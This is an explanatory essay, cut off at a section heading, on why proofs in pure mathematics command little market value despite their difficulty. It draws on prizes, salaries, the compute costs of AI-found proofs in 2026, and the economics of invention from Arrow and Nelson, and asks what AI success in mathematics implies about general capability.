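# Why pure mathematics earns little for its difficulty, and what AI success in mathematics shows about general capability

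## What do difficulty, economic value and general capability mean here?

Pure mathematics is the study of mathematical questions for their own sake. Applied mathematics uses mathematics to answer questions from outside the subject, such as how much lift a wing will give. Proving something new in pure mathematics is among the hardest intellectual work people do, yet the result sells for almost nothing, and most paid work with numbers needs far less mathematics. Since the summer of 2025, AI systems have gone from solving contest puzzles to solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. People disagree about what this implies for other kinds of work.

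Pure and applied mathematics differ in purpose rather than subject matter. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to design aircraft. A pure mathematician may ask whether the same equations could ever produce an infinite speed in an idealised fluid.

### Conjectures, proofs and Lean

A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but cannot yet prove. A proof is a chain of logical steps, without gaps, from accepted starting points to the statement, and a proven statement is called a theorem. Pierre de Fermat wrote in the 1630s that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. This stayed a conjecture until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. The proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

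No number of supporting cases adds up to a proof. Pagel points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, had passed numerical checks in its first 12 trillion relevant cases. It remained a conjecture until November 2026. A single failing case, however, is enough to disprove a conjecture. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 a computer search disproved this by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

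A frontier proof is a proof of a statement that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to settle. Disproofs count too, since disproving a conjecture means proving its negation.

Lean is a computer language in which an author writes a statement and every step of its proof in a form that a program can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the only job left for people is to make sure the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians had in mind. The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released as 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's shared library of mathematics, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already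 vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it ends in exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, logged 175,187 modules compiling without an error in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

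A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The people who write the questions usually know the answers, but *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark of unsolved problems. Mathematicians sort these problems by how significant a solution would be, and Epoch AI writes a separate program for each one to test any answer a system proposes.

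### Three measures of difficulty

"Hard" can mean that a task takes a skilled person many hours, that very few people can do it at all, or that a problem has stayed open for many years. These often go together, so it is easy to switch between meanings without noticing.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distrusts hours as a measure of difficulty, even though they look like the most objective one. In January 2026 he gave Epoch AI an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school students, where contestants have about an hour and a half per problem. Litt said a professional mathematician would take longer on many of those problems, because professionals lack a contestant's motivation and because contest problems call for a narrow set of techniques, whereas in research anything might be relevant. Ranking people by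 time would therefore put the contestant ahead of a professor who proves theorems the contestant could not begin to approach.

The number of years a problem has been open has a different flaw as a measure of difficulty, since it depends on how many people were trying to solve it. Litt guessed that for some problems only about ten people know what the words in the statement mean. He came across one problem in 2016, kept it in mind and solved it in 2024. The solution used an ingredient that did not exist until 2023, so a good part of those eight years was spent waiting. Litt and Aaron Landesman also solved a problem that had been open for 40 years, but they did not publish in the field's top journal, because the solution turned out not to be that interesting.

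The unit distance problem shows how much the measures can differ. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid to get a number that grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even an exponent this slightly above 1 beats Erdős's construction once n is large enough, because the extra exponent in his construction shrinks towards zero as n grows.

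In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues (2026) explain the proof and give their opinions of it. The problem had been open for 80 years, which suggests it was very hard, and Noga Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Yet the proof takes only a few pages in digested form, and a reader can follow it after a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory. Nobody knows how many hours a person would have needed to find it, since no person did. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed. Many people have one or two of the traits the solver needed, but few have them all. According to Thomas Bloom, the solver had to be a good mathematician who would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, think it worthwhile to carry the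 grid construction over to more exotic number systems, and know enough class field theory, a deep part of number theory, to see that the tools already existed.

Timothy Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, suggests a measure that gets closer to what mathematicians mean by hard. It is based on the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the string is k bits long and the reconstruction then takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could still try all 2ᵏ possible strings, a search that doubles with each extra bit. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. Choosing between proof and disproof is nominally one bit, but Gowers argues that this hint should count for more because hardly anyone thought the conjecture was false. By the standard formula, an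 expert who gave a disproof a one in twenty chance would gain log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Gowers still guesses that the full string was fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of different distances among n points. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has yet computed such a number for a real theorem.

None of these measures tracks how interesting a result is. Litt treats interest and difficulty as separate dimensions that correlate because people work on the interesting problems, so the ones still open tend to be hard. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) calls the second-best result of a whole career "shockingly easy to prove".

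### Market value, social value and the next unit

The market value of a theorem, or of the labour of proving one, is what buyers pay for it. Erdős offered $500 for an answer to the unit distance problem, so that theorem had a small price. A theorem's social value is its benefit to everyone, whether or not anyone pays for it. The appropriable share is the part of that benefit that the discoverer can turn into income. If a new theorem saves airlines $100 million in fuel and earns its author a pay rise worth $5,000, the appropriable share is 0.005%.

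Even for ordinary goods, price can differ greatly from usefulness. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that water, which nobody can live without, costs next to nothing, while diamonds, which have hardly any use, cost a great deal. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras explained why: price follows marginal value, the value of one more unit, rather than the total value of the stock. If V(n) is the total value people get from n units, the marginal value is V(n + 1) − V(n), which can be close to zero even when V(n) is enormous. A household would pay almost anything for its first few litres of water each day but very little for an extra litre to rinse the car. Diamonds are scarce enough that one more still sells for a high price.

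The Navier–Stokes equations show the same gap within mathematics. People use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow, so existing knowledge about them is worth a great deal. In September 2026 OpenAI added a proof that the idealised fluid in the equations can reach infinite speed. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, and Quanta Magazine reports no immediate practical consequences. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. The prize for the problem is $1 million, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

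Theorems are less uniform than litres of water, though. A new one may be a curiosity or may open up a field, and often nobody can tell which at the time. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would do new things with them, some of practical value. That forecast concerns social value, possibly decades away, and the results could still have no market value today. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao predicts a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". If Tao is right, proofs will become more like water, in that their total benefit could rise while the value of one more falls.

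### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* notes that these scores did not necessarily mean AI would get far in research, because Olympiad problems have known answers. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research-level questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. AI systems solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help.

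In the January interview, Litt predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems on its own within ten years. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by then.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came on 20 May 2026, from a model that OpenAI (2026) had been trying on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. Gowers wrote that if a human had written a paper with this result, it would have deserved acceptance without hesitation in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal.

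On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results, on problems where the main result had not improved for at least a decade, including how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. The model also wrote each argument in Lean. Senén Barro Ameneiro of the University of Santiago de Compostela told Science Media Centre Spain that the ten vary in difficulty and in apparent practical value. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without success.

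The Navier–Stokes proof came on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model working in parallel and exchanging messages, reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing it out in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The theorem concerns a fluid that begins at rest under a smooth outside force and reaches infinite speed in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, the approach draws heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had proved similar results with less smooth forces. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. By mid-September Litt had changed tone, describing AI systems in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026)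 as "autonomously resolving major open questions".

On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In one standard form, the hypothesis is that the number of primes below x differs from a smooth estimate by at most about √x times log x. Almost no one had thought it false, and mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that assume it.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. In the six months before the paper's publication on 2 December, AI systems or people with heavy AI assistance solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems. That is more than were solved in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four.

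| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate per problem | Resolved since May 2026 | Yearly rate per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

How often a problem is mentioned measures the attention it gets, and only loosely its difficulty. Litt had pointed out to Epoch AI that a great many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without bringing a proof any closer. Binder's figures are consistent with this, since before 2026 the most famous problems were solved at nearly the same yearly rate as those far down the list. Either fame has little to do with difficulty, or famous problems are harder but attract enough extra effort to make up for it. Binder acknowledges that several of the new proofs may turn out to have flaws, but a few failures would barely change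 the count.

### General capability

General capability is the ability to do well across many different kinds of tasks, including tasks that played no part in a system's training or testing. Range within mathematics is narrower than that, but still considerable. Litt calls research mathematics a high-dimensional skill, and knows of no other mathematician who can prove the same theorems he can. The AI results of 2026 span geometry, algebra, fluid dynamics and number theory, which is more than any one person covers. But they don't show how well the same systems would run a payroll or negotiate a lease.

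People interpret these results in two opposed ways. The first is the harder-to-easier inference, which holds that a system that can prove theorems that defeated professionals can also do the easier tasks that make up most paid work. OpenAI made a similar argument in May, saying that a model able to hold a complicated argument together has abilities that are also useful in engineering and medicine. The second is that mathematics is a special case, because its problems are completely stated and a computer can check the answers, which is seldom true of paid work. On this view, a frontier proof is strong evidence of skill in mathematics but weak evidence of skill at most other jobs.

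## What does anyone pay for a theorem, or for a person who can prove one?

Theorems have no standard price. People pay for them through prizes for a few famous problems, salaries and grants for the people who might solve those problems, and, since 2026, computing bills.

### Prizes

The best-known prizes for single theorems are the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prizes. No one has yet taken the money. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture but turned down the prize in 2010, and no one settled any of the other six problems before 2026.

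No AI-assisted proof has won a prize either, and the recent ones could not have won by now. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a solution appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. A proof published in December 2026 could not win before December 2028. The institute decides in private and may award nothing. It will also consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may add their author to the award. This could matter to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof draws on their work.

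On 4 December the institute welcomed the Riemann proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) but announced no award. It repeated that it had offered prize money to show the public that mathematics still has an open frontier, to stress the value of working on the deepest problems, and to recognise historic achievements. The money was never meant to buy proofs that someone needed.

Erdős's prizes were much smaller. Most ran from tens to hundreds of dollars, with a few in the thousands. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the amount reflected how important or difficult Erdős thought the problem was. His prize for the unit distance problem started at $300 and rose to $500 in 1995, according to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026). After Erdős died in 1996, his friend Ronald Graham kept paying the winners, some of whom framed the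 cheque instead of cashing it.

A prize is a round number that one sponsor picks in advance, whereas a market price results from competition among buyers and among sellers. The prize stays the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on the problem. The Clay prizes have not changed since 2000, so inflation has cut their purchasing power by nearly half. The sponsor also gets no special right to use the result.

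A prize does not have to cover the cost of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people each spend 10 years on a Millennium problem at a salary of $100,000 a year, and one of them solves it. Their time costs 100 × 10 × $100,000 = $100 million, and the $1 million prize covers 1% of that. Someone with a one in a hundred chance of winning can expect $10,000 for a decade of work, or $1,000 a year, and so needs another source of income.

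Princeton paid Andrew Wiles a salary during the seven years he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem before announcing a proof in 1993. In 1997 he also collected a German prize for the proof, which had been endowed in 1908 and was by then worth roughly $50,000.

### Salaries and grants

People who can prove theorems do earn a decent living. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, gives these figures for 2024, with the number of jobs rounded:

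| Occupation | Jobs | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 2,000 | $121,680 |
| Statisticians | 32,000 | $103,300 |
| Data scientists | 246,000 | $112,590 |
| Software developers | 1.7 million | $133,080 |

The median mathematician earns only about 9% less than the median software developer, but there are some 800 developers for every mathematician. Few of the 2,000 mathematicians prove theorems for their own sake, since the federal government, their largest employer, mostly hires them for defence, intelligence and other public work.

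Most pure mathematicians work at universities, and the bureau counts them as teachers. American colleges employ more than 40,000 teachers of mathematical subjects, at a median salary of around $80,000. That group includes many people at two-year colleges who do no research, while senior professors at research universities earn well over $100,000. The number of posts depends heavily on how many students need calculus, and doesn't rise in proportion to the number of theorems a department proves.

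The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of mathematical research at American universities, is the nearest thing to a direct buyer of theorems. In the early 2020s its Division of Mathematical Sciences spent about $250 million a year, under 3% of the foundation's budget, on all of mathematics, including statistics and applied mathematics. The money mostly pays for researchers' time, through summer salaries and funding for junior researchers and graduate students, and a grant holder who fails to prove the theorem in the proposal keeps the grant.

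Pay at the top of the AI market is far higher. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years. That total is about as much as the foundation spends on mathematics nationwide in a year. His contract is an extreme case and a poor guide to ordinary pay in AI, but no mathematician has ever had an offer close to it for proving theorems.

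### What trading firms buy

Trading firms are the clearest case of private employers paying pure mathematicians highly. The geometer James Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Simons preferred mathematicians, physicists and codebreakers to people from Wall Street. One early partner, James Ax, was a number theorist known for a theorem unrelated to share prices, about equations in an alternative number system called the p-adic numbers.

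Firms like this have no reason to pay for theorems, because any rival can read them in journals. They hire from fields with no common subject matter, such as number theory and astronomy, and compete for students who have never proved anything new. Jane Street, a large trading firm, tests applicants on probability puzzles and games, does not ask for a background in finance, and has advertised base salaries well above $200,000 for new graduates in New York.

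All this suggests that the firms are paying for ability and treat a doctorate or a contest medal as a sign of it. But the evidence is circumstantial, because firms keep their personnel records secret. Outsiders can't check whether the people who prove the best theorems become the best traders, or separate ability from persistence or programming skill.

Leonard Baum, another early partner of Simons, is one partial exception. He had helped invent a method for inferring hidden states from noisy data, which is an obvious thing to try on markets. But Baum and his colleagues had published it by 1970, so anyone could use it without paying them, though knowing when and how to apply it was still worth a salary.

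### When a thousand mathematicians came on the market

Mathematicians' salaries are little guide to how many more mathematicians employers would hire. The collapse of the Soviet Union was close to an experiment on that question. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, nearly a tenth of the total, emigrated after the borders opened, and many settled in the United States.

Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different fields for decades, and George Borjas and Kirk Doran used this difference in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians were especially strong in differential equations, for instance, while a larger share of Americans worked in statistics. Soviet émigrés therefore competed closely with some Americans and hardly at all with others. Borjas and Doran measured how far each American's earlier papers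 overlapped with Soviet fields and compared publications before and after 1992.

The calculation subtracts one change from another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans in heavily Soviet fields went from 2 papers a year to 1.5, while those in other fields went from 2 to 1.9. The first group lost 0.5 and the second 0.1, so the estimated effect of the arrivals is a loss of 0.4 papers a year. Subtracting the second group's loss accounts for anything that affected all American mathematicians at once, such as a recession or a cut in university budgets.

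Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped heavily with the newcomers' published less. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing altogether, and less likely to write a paper that drew exceptional attention. The newcomers' papers made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that they greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

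Some of the best mathematicians in the world had become available, and the United States mostly used them to replace mathematicians it already had. We would expect this if the number of university posts and journal pages hardly responds to the supply of talent, but it would be hard to explain if American institutions had an unmet demand for theorems.

Evidence from chemistry suggests that the result is not a general law of immigration. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of émigré chemists who had fled the Nazis. Patents and papers measure different things, and conditions in the 1930s differed from those in the 1990s. Still, a chemical company can pay for a second good chemist by selling what the chemist makes, which a mathematics department cannot do for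 a second good geometer.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of benefit. If the Soviet arrivals brought better methods, mathematics might have gained a lot without more papers being published. The study is much better evidence about demand for mathematicians than about the value of their work.

### The computing cost of a proof

In 2026 supply jumped again, this time because of machines. OpenAI put the cost of finding its ten August results at roughly $2,000, or $200 per result. That is the price of the tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, at the public rates for Sol, a model the company already sold. A person earning $100,000 a year makes about $2,000 in a week.

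The figure covers only the search for these ten solutions, not the later work of people who used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that it also leaves out part of the cost of developing the model and the cost of any failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on any of them.

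Counting failed attempts greatly raises the cost of each result. In October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 problems, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. But the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI described only 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved. Nobody outside the company knows what a failed attempt cost, but if it cost as much as a successful one, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

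Adamczewski and Bloom estimated the cost of solving a problem from attempts they ran themselves. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures from Erdős's problems, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 per attempt. An early version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. At Astra's 3% success rate, they put the expected cost at roughly $10,000 per solved problem, in line with the range above.

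The same model then tried again with larger budgets and settled three more problems. One was a 1931 question that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as the powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the model disproved this. Two of its four attempts succeeded, one for $405 and the other for $1,384. Erdős had offered $500 for an answer, $95 more than the cheaper of these attempts cost.

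However, the extra attempts were poor value overall. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each. The model solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47, while 172 repeated attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced nothing. So a proof costs little when the problem is within a model's reach, but nobody can say what a proof of any other problem would cost, and a customer could buy attempts from this model with no guarantee of getting a particular theorem.

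The Navier–Stokes proof was much more expensive. OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems in that effort, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. About 130 billion of those tokens went into Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same rate and fits Bubeck's estimate. OpenAI says it wanted to report on the progress of its models; it was not after the prize. The theorem was worth millions to OpenAI as a demonstration, but a demonstration loses value quickly once two or three companies have done something similar.

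Problems with known answers are at the other end of the scale. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that writes Lean proofs with a cheap Chinese model. The service proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an annual contest for North American undergraduates, at $0.17 per problem, including all failed attempts. *QED* (2026) reports that its free system costs about $50 to $1,000 per case on open research problems.

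When several sellers can make the same thing, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of making one more. AI models from different companies can already prove some of the same theorems. Within a day of OpenAI's August announcement, Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude Fable, without internet access, to solve five of the ten problems. OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. If a machine can find a proof for $10,000, nobody will pay a mathematician $100,000 to find it, except for what the mathematician learns in the process.

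The statistician Nate Silver asked how human mathematicians would have done with the same budget and strong incentives. Mowshowitz guesses that extra money would not have helped much in the short run, since good mathematicians are scarce, take years to train and were already trying hard. Computing is easier to scale. If Mowshowitz is right, a sudden rise in demand for proofs would mostly have raised mathematicians' pay before 2026, but would now mostly lead to more computing.

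If AI makes proofs cheaper, that doesn't have to lower the pay of everyone who can prove theorems. When something gets cheaper, demand often rises for what is used with it, and someone still has to choose the problems and understand the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom expect the impact of their five solutions to depend on experts doing that work. It is less clear whether anyone will pay for it, because the people who do it now mostly live on the same university salaries as before.

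### Why investors pay for AI mathematics

Investors are putting much larger sums into AI mathematics companies. Harmonic, which Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded in 2023, raised $75 million in 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million that November, when investors valued it at $1.45 billion. Its $295 million total is more than forty times the prize fund for all seven Millennium problems. Carina Hong's Axiom Math raised $64 million in October 2025 at a reported valuation of about $300 million. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians are leaving universities for these start-ups, as well as for OpenAI and Google.

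None of these investors expects to get the money back by selling theorems. Harmonic wants to sell reasoning that comes with a machine-checked proof that it is correct, especially for software where a mistake would do serious damage. Axiom has named quantitative finance as an early market, and also hopes to check software and chip designs. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. The valuations therefore already reflect a bet that AI that succeeds at hard mathematics will also succeed at easier work, so they aren't independent evidence that it will.

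Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, once advised a friend who wanted to start an AI business for pure mathematics. The only useful products Bessis could think of were tools for searching the literature and assistants for writing proofs, which would be hard to price and even harder to sell. Applications of mathematics in science and technology seemed a far larger market, and Wolfram Research had already shown that people will pay for software there. Bessis also describes a more cynical plan, which is to build something striking but useless, give the impression of having solved a great scientific problem, and hope that a large company buys the team. Bessis concluded that what really attracted investors was the promise of "solving mathematics", as DeepMind had solved chess and Go. This is one founder's reading of other people's motives, but it is consistent with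 companies raising hundreds of millions of dollars when pure mathematics offers them almost no market.

Software that has been proved correct does have buyers, since a fault in a bank's systems or an aircraft's controls can cost far more than a proof. The start-ups' problem is that proving software correct may become cheap too. The system behind *Eureka* solved 850 of 866 benchmark tasks in program verification, which means proving that code does what its specification requires. It used the same low-cost model as for the Putnam problems, with no training for the task.

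## Why does a hard theorem earn so little?

Difficulty makes something expensive to supply but doesn't create demand for it. A tunnel through granite costs more to dig than one through clay, but drivers won't pay a higher toll because of the granite. Neurosurgeons earn a lot because patients badly need operations that few people can perform, and they would earn nothing from an equally hard operation that no patient needed.

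One of the main findings in Nelson's (1959) survey, *The Economics of Invention*, was that inventors respond strongly to the profits they expect. The state of scientific knowledge matters largely because it affects what an invention costs. Difficulty also raises the cost of a theorem, and AI that reduces the difficulty lowers that cost. But if the only customer for a theorem would pay $50, cutting the cost of the proof from $100,000 to $10,000 still doesn't lead to a sale.

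Some buyers pay for difficulty itself. OpenAI wanted the Navier–Stokes proof as a demonstration, and trading firms seem to treat a doctorate in number theory as a sign of ability. But another equally hard theorem would have served them just as well, and they don't need to own or use the result. It is harder to explain why hardly anyone pays for the mathematics in a theorem.

### Everyone can use a published theorem

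Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can stop others from using it. Unlike a sack of flour, a published theorem is both, since a million engineers can use Pythagoras's theorem on the same afternoon and nobody can charge them for it.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why selling a discovery may not recover its cost. A discovery can be expensive to make but cost almost nothing to copy, so the first customer can become a rival seller. Suppose a proof cost $100,000 to produce, and 1,000 firms would each pay $500 for it, for a total of $500,000. The first firm to buy the proof could sell copies for $1, and the price would collapse long before the author recovered the $100,000.

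A buyer also can't judge what a piece of knowledge is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out that even general information about the nature of a discovery can be commercially useful to a buyer who then decides not to buy. In mathematics, that information can be a large part of the discovery. Anyone selling the disproof of the unit distance conjecture would have had to mention that it was a disproof, and hardly anyone had thought of looking for one.

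Cryptography partly solves this problem. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under a standard assumption about encryption, someone who has a proof can convince another person that it exists without revealing any of its steps. A seller could use this technique to show a buyer that the proof is genuine. But the buyer would then learn for free that the theorem is true, which for many purposes is all the buyer wanted.

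Keeping a result secret is worthwhile only if the owner can benefit from using it. In 1535, Niccolò Tartaglia had such a result, a method for solving cubic equations, which contain an x³ term. Italian mathematicians at the time competed for reputation in public contests, and Tartaglia won one by solving all 30 of his opponent's problems. In 1539 he told Gerolamo Cardano the method in return for a promise not to publish it. Cardano published it in 1545, after learning that someone else had found it before Tartaglia.

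Trading firms keep their methods secret for a similar reason. Most pure theorems offer no way to profit from secrecy, and it is hard to see how Wiles could have made money from a secret proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Rewards such as university posts and prizes generally go to people who publish, which makes the theorem free for anyone to use.

### Why basic research is the worst case

Arrow expected companies to underinvest in research generally, and most of all in basic research, which he thought "especially unlikely to be rewarded". In his example, someone discovers that a metal resists great heat, which prompts another inventor to test chemically related metals. In principle, that inventor owes the discoverer a fee, and so does everyone who profits from the results. A patent system that collected all these fees would be impossibly complicated. A theorem in pure mathematics is usually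 even further from a product than the metal is, because the people most likely to use it are mathematicians proving other theorems.

Research is also risky, and it is hard to insure against failure because insurance would weaken the researcher's incentive to succeed. Arrow noted that a large company can spread the risk by running many small projects. A sponsor can also pay for a researcher's best judgement instead of a specific result, much as a client pays a lawyer. Grants in mathematics work this way.

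Richard Nelson had reached similar conclusions three years before Arrow, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). Nobody can predict which industry will benefit from a basic discovery, so a company gets the most out of basic research if it sells many kinds of products. Du Pont let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long molecules without a practical aim, because a chemical company of its size could expect to use almost any new chemistry. His work led to nylon. It is hard to name a company that could count on using whatever theorems its mathematicians proved. AT&T probably came closest, at Bell Labs, while it had a near-monopoly on American telephones.

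Nelson also argued that if companies do any basic research, this suggests society should pay for more of it, provided university research is at least as productive for the money. A company funds basic research only up to the point where its own extra revenue covers the extra cost. Society gains more than the company does, so even the last project the company funds is worth more to society than it costs.

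Harold Demsetz objected in 1969 that Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal that governments can't reach either. The objection is reasonable against the claim that the state should step in, but it doesn't give anyone a way to charge for a theorem. Nelson himself came to think the argument was incomplete. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he complains that economists treat universities as a response to market failure, when universities have their own traditions and scientific communities have their own ways of working. Much of the money for mathematical research comes through teaching. Arrow called the good fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident", and pure mathematics depends on that fit more than most subjects do.

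### Would patents help?

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to exploit an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. Mathematical truths as such don't qualify. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on a way of converting numbers from one binary format to another, because it would in effect have been a patent on the mathematics. But in 1981 the same court allowed a patent on a rubber-curing process that used a well-known equation to decide when to open the mould.

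So the person who builds something practical on a theorem may get a patent, while the person who proved the theorem gets nothing from it. But the boundary between a theorem and a practical application is not always clear. In 1988 AT&T patented Narendra Karmarkar's fast method for linear programming, a way of finding the best use of limited resources such as aircraft and crews. The company priced a computer system that ran the method at $8.9 million but found few customers, and other researchers soon published competing methods.

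Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent laws of nature or descriptions of natural phenomena, but he says he was wrong. American courts still endorse the principle, but they have allowed patents on purified adrenaline, on the grounds that adrenaline never occurs pure in nature. They also allowed patents on isolated genes until 2013, when the Supreme Court ended patents on naturally occurring genes. Nelson regrets the trend because the owner of a patent on basic science can shut out competing researchers, and progress usually needs many people trying different approaches. Mathematicians would have the same worry if someone could own a widely used theorem.

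Arrow's analysis of royalties suggests that even a perfect patent would be a poor solution. Suppose a product costs $60 to make and sells for $60. At a price of p dollars, 100 − p people buy it, so it has 40 customers. A mathematician finds a method that cuts the cost to $10 and charges manufacturers a royalty on each item. The most profitable royalty is $45, which lowers the price to $55. Then 45 people buy the product, and the mathematician collects 45 × $45 = $2,025.

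The patent rewards discovery only by restricting the use of a method that costs nothing to share. If the method were free, the price would fall to $10, 90 people would buy, and customers would be better off by $3,250 in total. The royalty earns the mathematician 62% of that amount, but half of those 90 people go without a product they would have bought at cost, and about $1,000 of possible benefit is lost.

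### Practical uses are distant and late

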